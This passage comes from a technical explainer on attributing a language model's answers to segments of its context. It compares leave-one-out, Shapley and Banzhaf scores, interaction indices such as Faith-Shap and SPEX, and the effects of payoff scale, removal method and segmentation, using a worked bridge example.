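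Leave-one-out finds the segment whose removal lowers the probability most, so no method can beat it on the top-k drop when k is 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for that case. Banzhaf values have an advantage on the LDS because they give the linear fit with the least squared error over random contexts, and that fit also has the highest correlation with the contexts' payoffs. This is guaranteed only for ordinary correlation, whereas the LDS uses rank correlation, so another set of scores could occasionally do slightly better.

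The bridge example shows how much the choice of measure matters. This table gives drops in units of payoff and ordinary correlations over all 128 contexts.

| Measure | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing the top segment | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Drop after removing the top three | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Drop after removing the top five | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Correlation with payoffs of random contexts | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

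Shapley values do worst when one segment is removed, because the top-scoring segment is a copy, and best when three are removed, because the top three include every copy. An experimenter who picks a rule because it did well on a benchmark may therefore be adopting the bias built into the benchmark's measure. That would be circular if the aim was to find which rule gives the right reference attribution.

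### Noise in the payoffs

Payoffs can vary from run to run. This is a minor problem if the experimenter can read the probability of the original answer directly. If they have to estimate it by asking the model several times and counting how often the answer appears, chance affects every payoff, and two segments with similar scores may swap ranks.

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied this problem for training data, where the payoff of a set of examples is the accuracy of a model trained on them. They considered pairs of players (here, segments) in which segment i is ahead of segment j by at least τ, meaning that for every set size, adding i instead of j raises the average payoff by at least τ. A rule's safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the payoffs that could reverse the order of such a pair, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all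 2<sup>n</sup> payoffs.

Wang and Jia proved that Banzhaf has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. Compared with leave-one-out's, the margins are larger by these factors:

- Shapley: (n − 1)/√(Σ 1/C(n − 2, s)), with s running from 0 to n − 2
- Banzhaf: 2<sup>n/2 − 1</sup>

The factors are 3.7 and 5.7 with seven segments, and 13 and 512 with 20. The most damaging change is to the payoffs with the largest weights, and Banzhaf values have no such payoffs because they weight all of them equally.

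Banzhaf's advantage is useful, but the exponential factor makes it look larger than it is, because if every payoff has noise of a fixed size, the total noise also grows with the number of contexts. Suppose that each of the 128 payoffs in the bridge example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in a score then has a standard deviation of 1.41 for leave-one-out, 0.32 for Shapley and 0.18 for Banzhaf. But leave-one-out uses only 8 of the 128 runs. Running each of those 8 contexts 16 times would reduce its noise to 0.35. With the same number of runs, Banzhaf is therefore about twice as precise as leave-one-out.

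Wang and Jia scored 20 training images in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training, and found that Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than the others. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. However, a stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. When they used the scores to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf beat Shapley on 8 of 13 datasets, tied on 1 and lost on 4, sometimes by a wide margin.

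### Error bounds for the regression

Liaw and colleagues object that methods like ContextCite have no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when segments interact. Liu and colleagues supply a guarantee for the regression without a penalty. Kernel Banzhaf draws random contexts in complementary pairs and fits a linear function by least squares. Write φ for the list of true Banzhaf values and ‖φ‖² for the sum of their squares. With a number of runs on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(δε), the estimate satisfies

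‖estimate − φ‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖²

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is the squared error of the best linear fit divided by the sum of its squared fitted values. Stronger interactions increase γ, so the experimenter needs more runs for the same accuracy.

The fit has no constant term, so a high average payoff also increases γ. In the bridge example γ is about 15, but subtracting the average payoff of 27 first lowers it to 0.8. The bound also requires more runs than segments, so it doesn't apply to 32 runs on 98 sentences, where ContextCite has to rely on most of the sentences being irrelevant.

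Liu and colleagues compared Kernel Banzhaf with two simpler estimators on eight datasets with between 8 and 241 features, using 20 runs per feature. The first estimator samples marginal contributions separately for each feature. The second, which Wang and Jia proposed, takes the average payoff of the sampled contexts that contain a feature and subtracts the average payoff of those that don't. This uses every run in every feature's score, and Wang and Jia proved that no other semivalue can be estimated this way.

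The table gives the range, across the eight datasets, of the median squared error as a percentage of ‖φ‖².

| Estimator | Median squared error |
|---|---|
| Kernel Banzhaf | at most 0.12% |
| Sampled marginal contributions | 0.19–1.73% |
| Difference of averages | 3.7–5.5% |

With random noise added to the payoffs, Kernel Banzhaf did best at low noise levels and about as well as the difference of averages at high ones. Sampling marginal contributions did worst, probably because each contribution is the difference between two noisy payoffs. The main experiments used decision trees on tabular data, and exact Banzhaf values are easy to compute for such trees. These experiments are good evidence about the estimators but don't show how noisy a language model's payoffs are.

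### Totals that shrink as evidence repeats

Banzhaf values don't add up to the value of the whole context, and repetition can make the gap very large. If k segments each report the council's order, each report has a Banzhaf value of 24/2<sup>k−1</sup>, because it contributes only when all the others are missing. The rest of the bridge example is unchanged in this table.

| Reports of the order | Banzhaf value of each | Sum over the reports | Share of all Banzhaf values | Share of all Shapley values |
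|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 51% | 59% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 21% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3% | 59% |

Removing all the reports lowers the payoff by 24 in every row. Dividing by the sum of the scores doesn't help, as the fourth column shows, so Banzhaf values are a poor reference for a self-explanation that gives percentages. 2-efficiency doesn't prevent the decline either, since it only covers merging two existing segments.

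Wang and Jia reply that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, where the units of the payoff are often arbitrary and many applications need only a ranking. But adding reports changes the ranking too. Each report ranks above the river segments when there are three reports and far below them when there are six. A user who asked for the most important segments would then find the council's order only near the end of the list.

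### Scores for a half-empty context

The scores shrink because Banzhaf values average over all subsets of the context, and most subsets are missing about half of the segments. With 100 segments, around 96 per cent of subsets contain between 40 and 60 of them. If the context holds ten copies of a fact, a random subset almost always includes at least two, so removing one changes nothing. If an answer needs five separate facts, only one subset in 32 contains them all.

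Deleting half of the sentences can also change what the others mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. Leave-one-out causes this problem only when it removes the middle sentence, but deleting random halves causes it in half of the contexts that keep the last sentence.

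ContextCite's high LDS only partly answers this objection. It shows that the scores predict the effect of removing segments at random, but the test contexts are also half empty. The top-k drop is more informative about the original context when k is small, because most of the segments are still in place.

An experimenter could instead keep each segment with a higher probability p. Marichal and Mathonet prove that if the regression weights each context by its probability under p, it gives the semivalue that the recipe of Dubey and colleagues produces when t is fixed at p.

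With p at 0.9, each run on a context of 100 segments would usually keep between 84 and 96 of them. Getting the same precision would take nearly three times as many runs if the noise stayed the same, because each segment would be missing less often. In the bridge example, the river segments would score 9 each, the wind forecast 7, and each of the three reports of the council's order only 0.24. These scores describe how the model behaves on contexts much closer to the one it read, but, as with leave-one-out, they give little credit to each copy of repeated information.

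## What a single score per segment hides when segments interact

Every rule so far gives each segment one number. Two segments have three payoffs besides the empty context's, so two scores cannot determine them all, and very different contexts can have the same scores. In the table, the empty context has a payoff of 0, and each pair of scores is for A and B.

| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
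|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Joint evidence: the answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Cancelling: each works alone, but not together | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

As the copies P and Q showed, leave-one-out can tell copies from joint evidence and Shapley values cannot. Banzhaf values cannot either.

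Segments can also cancel each other, though this is rarer. For example, a user asks whether the smell in a sink will go away. Segment A reports that someone poured in vinegar, and segment B that someone added baking soda at the same time. Either might remove a smell, but the two neutralise each other, so a model that reads both may be no more confident of "yes" than a model that reads neither. Adding either segment then changes the payoff by 1 if the other is absent and by −1 if it is present, so each segment's Shapley and Banzhaf values are 0, the average of these changes.

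With the signs reversed, the answer can depend on both segments. Suppose a lamp is on at noon, and two segments each report that someone later pressed its switch once. The model answers "on". With only one of the reports it would answer "off", and with neither it would answer "on". The Shapley and Banzhaf values are still 0, so an experimenter who reads 0 as "not used" would reject a correct self-explanation that names both reports. Leave-one-out gives each report a score of 1, but it gives the same scores for joint evidence, where the context as a whole raises the payoff. Here the payoff is the same with both reports as with neither.

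The null axiom gives zero to a segment that never matters, but a segment that matters a great deal can also score zero if its positive and negative effects cancel. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists relevant features with a Shapley value of zero among the ways these values can mislead. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that people will overlook such features, and concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That conclusion seems too strong, because zero is the correct average of 1 and −1. The mistake is to treat an average of zero as proof that a segment is irrelevant.

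### Copies and joint evidence with k segments

When k segments are worth 1 together, their Shapley and Banzhaf scores are still the same whether the segments are copies or joint evidence. A copy contributes only when all the others are missing, and a jointly needed segment contributes only when all the others are present. These two situations are equally likely in a random order (Shapley) and in a random subset (Banzhaf), so the scores match.

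| Score of each segment | k segments | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, copies or joint evidence | 1/k | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf, copies or joint evidence | 1/2<sup>k−1</sup> | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Leave-one-out, copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, joint evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any payoff function v, let v*(S) be the drop in payoff from removing S from the full context. If v describes copies, v* describes joint evidence, and vice versa. Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same under v and v*, because both rules weight a context with s other segments present the same as one with s other segments missing. They therefore cannot distinguish what a set of segments adds to an empty context from what removing it takes away from the full one.

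A semivalue that keeps each other segment with probability 0.9 does separate the two cases, giving each of two copies a score of 0.1 and each of two jointly needed segments 0.9. But a segment that has no copy and adds 0.1 in every context would also score 0.1, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a segment has a copy.

### The pairwise interaction index

What the scores leave out is how one segment changes the effect of another. For segments i and j and a set T of other segments, this is

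Δ<sub>ij</sub>v(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T),

or i's marginal contribution when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains the sign through two players who are deciding whether to team up. It is positive if they achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve separately, negative if they achieve less, and zero if teaming up makes no difference. It equals −1 for the copies, 1 for the joint evidence, −2 for the vinegar and baking soda, and 2 for the lamp.

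With more than two segments, there is one such number for every T, so an index has to average them. The Shapley interaction index gives each size of T, from 0 to n − 2, a total weight of 1/(n − 1) and divides it equally among the sets of that size. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every T the same weight, 1/2<sup>n−2</sup>.

In the bridge example, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are both 10 for the two river segments. For any two of the three reports of the council's order, Δ is −24 if the third is missing and 0 if it is present, so both indices are −12. Both are 0 for two segments from different groups. For k copies of a segment worth 1, any two have a Shapley interaction index of −1/(k − 1) and a Banzhaf interaction index of −1/2<sup>k−2</sup>. For joint evidence, the indices are the same size but positive.

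Averaging over T can also hide interactions. If two segments act as copies when a third is missing and as joint evidence when it is present, the two effects can cancel and give an index of 0. The sign of the index can also change with the scale of the payoff, for example when it is measured in probabilities instead of log-odds.

Signs are harder to read for groups of three or more. The three reports of the council's order have a three-way index of +24, the same as three segments that the answer needs together, even though any one of the reports is enough alone. The index is positive because adding the third report raises the interaction between the other two from negative to zero. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) observes that one might expect a negative index when each member of a group can succeed alone, and a positive one when the group succeeds only if everyone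 takes part.

### Axioms for interactions

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) sets out which axioms extend from single segments to groups. Linearity, symmetry and the null axiom extend easily, and both indices satisfy them. Under the null axiom, for example, a segment that never changes the payoff has no interaction with any other. The Banzhaf interaction index also satisfies a form of 2-efficiency: when two segments are merged, their interaction with a third is the sum of their separate interactions with it.

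Efficiency does not carry over to either index. The Shapley values of single segments already add up to the whole payoff, so adding the interactions usually overshoots or undershoots it. For joint evidence worth 1, the two Shapley values and the interaction add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations* points out that this is reasonable in game theory, where nobody would pay two players separately and then again as a pair. The index gives extra information about how the payoff is split.

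The axioms that single out the Shapley value also no longer determine a unique rule. Grabisch and Roubens restored uniqueness in 1999 with a recursive axiom. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes the axiom as requiring that the interaction within a group equal the interaction among all but one of its members when the remaining member is present, minus their interaction when it is absent. Tsai and colleagues find this less natural than Shapley's own axioms. They instead extend the regression behind Kernel SHAP by adding a coefficient for every pair of segments, or for every group up to a chosen size. They prove that only one choice of regression weights gives an index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null axiom and efficiency, and they call this index Faith-Shap. Equal weights give Faith-Banzhaf, which satisfies 2-efficiency in place of efficiency.

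With two segments, the regression has enough coefficients to match every payoff.

| Case | A | B | A and B as a pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Joint evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

These scores distinguish all the cases and still add up to the payoff of the full context. In the bridge example, Faith-Shap with pairs gives the wind forecast 7, each report of the council's order 20, each pair of reports −12, and the river pair 10. The paintwork and the individual river segments get 0, so the sum is 7 + 60 − 36 + 10 = 41. The fit isn't exact, because one report gets 20 and two get a total of 28, although the true value is 24 in both cases. Still, adding pairs to the best linear fit raises the share of variation it explains from 55 to 90 per cent.

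### Finding interactions in long inputs

A context with 100 segments has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It writes the payoff as a sum of terms, one for each group of segments. Each term is added when an even number of the group's segments are present and subtracted when an odd number are. Apart from its sign, the term for a group of k segments equals the group's Banzhaf interaction index divided by 2^k, so finding the large terms means finding the large interactions.

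SPEX finds them in four steps:

1. It runs the model on a structured batch of contexts, chosen so that the many unknown terms collapse into a few hundred sums. Since few terms are large, many of these sums contain only one large term.
2. It repeats the batch with certain segments switched from present to missing or the reverse. A switch flips a term's sign if it affects an odd number of the term's segments, so the pattern of flips identifies the group.
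3. It takes the switches from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy channels, which allows it to read the pattern despite interference from the small terms.
4. It subtracts each term it has found from the other sums, which can expose further terms, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the terms predict the model's output on random contexts. The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for HotpotQA questions answered by the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Each segment is a sentence, and the second column of scores comes from Faith-Banzhaf with pairs.

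| Sentences in the context | Banzhaf values | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

Single scores miss at least 47 per cent of the variation at every length. SPEX's lead is largest for short contexts, where larger groups matter. Above 16 sentences, it does about as well as fitting every pair, but it also works when there are too many pairs to fit. On film reviews of more than 1,000 words, with words as segments and a small classifier as the model, SPEX reached 0.71, compared with 0.59 for Banzhaf values.

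In one HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer. The strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among those three. A list of single scores could have ranked them highly, but it could not have shown that the model used them together.

The main drawback is the number of runs, about 31,000 for a context of 100 segments in these experiments. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a group of segments is among the strongest interactions, the smaller groups within it usually are too. *ProxySPEX* uses this pattern to cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest.

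ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random contexts and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the payoffs. Such trees learn nested interactions well from few examples, and ProxySPEX uses a simple procedure to extract the interactions from the trained trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy. With between 1,300 and 5,300 runs for 100 segments, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses. LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs increased, as expected if it is limited by giving each segment a single score rather than by the number of runs.

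Butler and colleagues found in simulations that ProxySPEX's trees do worse when large interactions don't contain smaller ones. Cancelling segments have this structure, because their Banzhaf values are zero and the whole effect is in the pair. So ProxySPEX may be more likely to miss the interactions for which single scores are most misleading.

### An audit with planted evidence

These experiments show that accounting for interactions improves predictions, but not whether a method can correctly label two segments as copies. Brom and Weigang (2026) tested this in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* by planting evidence whose role they knew. They studied typed decision models, small classifiers that read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option.

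Such labels are needed even for ordinary requests. In one Portuguese request about time zones, the word "horária" accounted for almost all of the decision's probability of 0.997. In another, for reminders about calendar events, the model was even more confident, but removing any single word changed almost nothing.

For the test, they inserted five invented words into the training data and set the correct decision for each example that contained them. One word determined the first decision by itself, either of two others determined the second, and the last two determined the third only when both appeared. The model learned all three rules with at least 96.8 per cent accuracy.

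Training produced the right answers but often not the intended structure. The payoffs matched the planted structure in every test item with interchangeable words, but in only 35 to 38 per cent of items with a unique word and 3 to 6 per cent of those with a joint pair. Each word in a joint pair already shifted the log-odds by a median of 2.4 on its own, although the two together shifted them by about 17. Brom and Weigang therefore treat only the interchangeable words as a valid ground truth.

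Each method had to label the evidence in those items as unique, redundant, joint or none. Macro F1 scores each label on how often the method is right when it uses that label and how many of the label's true cases it finds, then averages over the labels. A perfect score is 1.

| Detection method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, which looks for interactions hierarchically | 0.889 |
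| Sign of the leave-one-out score minus the effect of adding the segment to an empty context | 0.773 |
| Exact interactions measured from the empty context | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of single words and pairs | 0.300 |

All the methods used probabilities rounded to two decimals, as a company's server might return them, except the exact interactions, which used unrounded ones. The exact interactions still did worse than three of the other methods, perhaps because they depend on nearly empty inputs, while the Shapley interaction index averages over many inputs.

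The sign method needs only 2n + 2 runs, or 16 in the bridge example. There it gives 0 − 24 = −24 for each report of the council's order, 10 − 0 = 10 for each river segment, and 0 for the wind forecast and the paintwork. It therefore flags all three copies, but doesn't identify which segments are copies of one another.

The audit is good evidence that interaction indices can detect copies, but it covers invented words in a small classifier with at most eight units per input. It doesn't show how well the indices would detect joint evidence, or copies of a fact in a chatbot's context.

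### What a self-explanation would have to state

A list of segments, with or without percentages, doesn't describe how they combine. An experimenter can check what a self-explanation implies about interactions only if it describes how the segments relate, because each such description implies how removing A, B or both should lower the payoff.

| Claim about A and B | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both |
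|---|---|---|---|
| "Either of these would have sufficed" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I needed both" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Each added support of its own" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Each reverses the other" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four runs, including one with the full context, are enough to tell all four claims apart. Leave-one-out scores can tell only the first claim apart from the others, because the other three differ only when both segments are missing.

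For the bridge, an accurate self-explanation could read: "The wind forecast mattered on its own. Any one of the three reports of the council's order would have been enough. The two river segments mattered only together." An experimenter can test the claim about the reports in four runs, one with all three removed and three that each keep only one. The river claim takes three runs, the forecast claim one, and the full context one. A tenth run, without the paintwork, checks whether the explanation was right to leave it out. Testing every combination of the seven segments would take 128 runs, but ten are enough here because the self-explanation identifies which groups to test.

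If the model names only S2 and S3 as alternatives, its claim that either would have sufficed is true but fails the test, because S4 still reports the order. Methods like SPEX are useful for finding groups that the model omits, because they search for interactions without relying on its account.

The model's own knowledge can act as a further copy of a fact, one that an experimenter cannot remove. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* finds that attribution scores differ between facts that appear only in the context and facts that the model also learned in training. No index computed over segments can include this copy in a pair. A complete self-explanation would need to add "I would have said this anyway", and an experimenter can test this claim by removing every segment that states the fact.

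## Choices made before any axiom applies

The axioms and interaction indices all assume a table of payoffs, which an experimenter has to produce first. Covert and colleagues describe every explanation by removal as a combination of three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. They created more than 60 new methods by recombining the options used in existing ones. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf are options for the third choice only. With text, the experimenter also has to decide how to divide it into segments. These earlier decisions can change the scores as much as the choice of rule does.

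### The scale of the payoff

Suppose a user asks whether a restaurant suits vegetarians, and the model answers "yes". Segment C is a menu with many meatless dishes, and segment D is a review by a vegetarian who enjoyed the food. With neither segment, the log-odds of "yes" are −2, and each segment adds 3. The table shows these contexts on four scales.

| Scale | Neither | One of them | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley and Banzhaf, each | Interaction |
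|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.36 |
| Log-probability | −2.13 | −0.31 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 1.05 | −1.52 |
| 1 if the probability exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

In log-odds, C and D don't interact. In probability they look partly redundant, because probability can't exceed 1 and whichever comes second has less room to raise it. On the last scale, which records only whether the answer flips, they are fully redundant, and leave-one-out gives both zero. The model behaves identically in all four rows, yet the self-explanation "each added support of its own" is right in log-odds, and "either would have sufficed" is right on the answer-flip scale.

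There are arguments for both scales. Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so a log-odds payoff shows no interaction between them, as a statistician would expect. The argument for the other scale is that the user sees only the answer, and either segment alone would have been enough to produce it.

The scale matters even more in the bridge example. The council's order alone raises the probability of "yes" from 10 to 55 per cent, while everything else together raises it only to 38 per cent. On the answer-flip test, the payoff is therefore 1 if any copy of the order is present and 0 otherwise. The wind forecast, which ranks first under Banzhaf in log-odds, and the river segments, which ranked first under leave-one-out, now score 0 under every rule. Each copy of the order scores 1/3 under Shapley, 1/4 under Banzhaf and 0 under leave-one-out.

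Leave-one-out rankings are less sensitive to the payoff scale than Shapley and Banzhaf rankings. They depend only on the order of the payoffs after each single removal. Switching between probability, log-probability and log-odds preserves that order, and the answer-flip test can create ties but not reversals. Under Shapley and Banzhaf, the scale affects how much each context counts, so with three or more segments, two of them can swap places in the ranking.

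*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* measured this kind of effect on 120 questions, using gradients instead of removals. With the model, the prompts and the explained word fixed, the ranking of prompt words by their effect on the explained word's probability had a correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking by their effect on its log-probability.

### Payoffs from text alone

Many companies' servers return text without probabilities, so an experimenter has to compare each new answer with the original. The crudest comparison is an exact match. *RepoShapley* (2026), which selects useful code snippets for a model that completes programs, tried exact match, similarity of spelling and average log-probability as payoffs for Shapley values, and log-probability worked best. Exact match gives no credit to a snippet that brings the model closer to the right code without getting it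 there. Any payoff based on newly written text can also jump, because a small change in the context may lead the model to write a very different answer.

*llmSHAP* (2025) instead converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses its similarity to the original answer's embedding as the payoff. This gives partial credit, but "20:00" and "18:00" may have similar embeddings even though only one is the museum's closing time on Friday. *llmSHAP* also warns that some of Shapley's axioms can fail when the model picks its words at random. A segment that has no effect on the model can then get a nonzero score, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws.

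*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared six payoffs, or ways of turning an answer into a number. Its method, MExGen, scores parts of a context by dropping them. One payoff was the average log-probability of the original answer's words. The other five needed only the text of the original and new answers, and included embedding similarity, BERTScore (which matches the two answers word by word) and the log-odds that one answer entails the other.

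On news summaries by a small model, the scores from the five text-only payoffs had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the scores from log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because the segments it ranked highest also mattered under other measures of damage.

Of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 per cent thought the scores explained the summary better when the payoff was BERTScore, and 35 per cent chose log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that having access only to a model's text, without its log-probabilities, may therefore be no disadvantage in some cases. This seems doubtful, because the participants judged how convincing the highlighted passages looked, which is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

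Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use more than the probability of the answer. At each word of the original answer, they compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word with and without a sentence of the context. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit per word, and add it up over the answer. This measure identified the annotated evidence better than several other distance measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can grow without limit when removing a sentence makes a word almost impossible.

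A distance has no sign, however, so a sentence that made the original answer less likely gets a positive score, just like one that supported it. Such a payoff can be used to test the claim "this sentence affected my answer" but not "this sentence counted in favour of my answer".

### Ways to remove a segment

An experimenter can remove segment B, the museum's Friday rule, in at least four ways to see what the model would do without it.

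| Method | What takes the place of B | Positions of later text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Move forward | The remaining text may no longer fit together |
| Placeholder | A fixed symbol or phrase | Stay the same if the lengths match | The model may react to the placeholder |
| Masked attention | B itself, hidden from all other words | Stay the same | The text has a gap that ordinary text never has |
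| Replacement | Other text, such as a sentence about the café | Stay roughly the same | The new text has effects of its own |

Position matters because a model may use the same text differently in different places. If an experimenter deletes S1, the wind forecast, from the bridge example, then S2, the council's order, becomes the first segment. Suppose the model gives the first segment more weight, which adds 3 to the payoff of the council's order. Deleting the forecast then removes 7 from the total payoff and adds 3, so the forecast scores 4. Hiding the forecast instead would leave S2 in second place and give the forecast a score of 7.

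*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example from a real classifier in which the attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. Deleting the word "is" from the sentence raised it to 0.12, while replacing "is" with a symbol for an unknown word raised it only to 0.08. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) masks attention to avoid this shift, and because deletion requires splitting the text into tokens again. Attention masking requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts to a server can't use it.

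Researchers disagree about which placeholder should replace a removed word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask symbol and describes it as a clean baseline that introduces nothing unfamiliar. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* avoids that symbol because some models learn in training to fill it in with a fitting word, which makes the missing word look less important than it was. The symbol is also a problem for models that weren't trained with it, because they haven't learned what it means.

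Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that unfamiliar input is a problem because it makes scores depend partly on the random numbers from which training started, whereas people expect a score to reflect what the model learned. Suppose a classifier learns from single words, and an experimenter scores each word by replacing it with a mask symbol. Hase et al. accept that the replacement caused the change in the output, because the experimenter changed nothing else. But the training data never included the symbol, so the model's output for it depends largely on those random numbers, and every score includes that output.

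Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of small text classifiers. They removed the same random words each way and measured the loss of accuracy, taking a larger loss as a sign of less familiar input. Masked attention and the mask symbol caused the smallest losses. Deletion reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than masked attention. Averaging over plausible replacement words, which should have produced the most natural text, often reduced accuracy by more than 10 points more than the best method.

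This last result seems to conflict with *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), which introduced averaging over replacements to keep the input similar to the training data. In that paper, replacing a word with zeros, the older method, gave high scores to punctuation and words like "to", and averaging corrected this. The two findings are compatible if plausible replacements resemble the training data but add information of their own. For example, a likely substitute for "good" in a film review is "bad", which changes the verdict instead of leaving it open.

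*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two ways to replace removed text. An experimenter can draw the replacement independently of the remaining text, which may produce a context that makes little sense, or choose one that fits what remains. A fitting replacement has a different drawback for attribution, because it may restate the fact that was removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no measurable benefit from filling gaps with fitting words rather than leaving them empty.

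Training can make the choice of removal method matter less. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on extra copies of the data with most words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. But the training produces a different model, so this approach can't explain an answer that an existing chatbot has given.

The problem is probably smaller for segments than for words, because removing one of seven retrieved documents still leaves an ordinary prompt, while removing a verb leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Newer models may also be more robust. *SyntaxShap* (2024) found little difference between masked attention and random replacement words on Mistral 7B, and the explanation methods it compared ranked in the same order under both. These are average results, so the score of a particular segment could still change.

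### What the model already knows

What the model learned in training determines the payoff of the empty context. Suppose the model's log-odds that the restaurant is suitable were 1 instead of −2 with no context, and C and D still added 3 each. Their scores in log-odds would stay at 3, but their Shapley values in probability would fall from 0.43 to 0.13. Their scores on the answer-flip test would be 0 under every rule, because the model would answer "yes" in all four contexts.

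*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this by training three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents to change what they knew. Before and after this training, the researchers scored the passages in the same contexts, each made up of three passages from the collection and three from documents the models had not seen. They compared the two rankings with a measure that gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Across four attribution methods, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33.

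The paper treats this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. That seems wrong for a contributive claim, since a model that knows a fact depends less on a passage stating it, and the passage's score should fall. However, the scores don't reveal whether the model has learned a passage. When the researchers used them to guess which passages came from the training documents, their guesses were about as accurate as chance.

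Li and colleagues suggest reporting that no passage was used when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model either answered from memory or had only irrelevant passages. But they remove one sentence at a time, so sentences the model did use can also score this low if the passages contain copies of them.

### Where one segment ends and the next begins

The experimenter could give the model the three news items about the council's order as three documents or as one page with three paragraphs. The table shows the items' scores, in log-odds, when two or all three are merged. The other segments' scores don't change.

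| Segments | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, S3 and S4 separate | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8 | 6, 6, 6 |
| S2 and S3 merged, S4 separate | 0, 0 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| All three merged | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Merging S2 and S3 leaves their joint Banzhaf value at 12, as 2-efficiency requires, but lowers their joint Shapley value from 16 to 12. The leave-one-out value stays at 0 until all the copies are merged, when it rises to 24.

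The score of S4 also changes, although the experimenter did nothing to it. It rises from 6 to 12 under Banzhaf and from 8 to 12 under Shapley, because S4 now shares credit with one other player instead of two. 2-efficiency preserves only the combined score of the pair that merges. The merger also moves the council's order above the wind forecast in the Banzhaf ranking, so a self-explanation that names the forecast as most important passes before the merger and fails after it.

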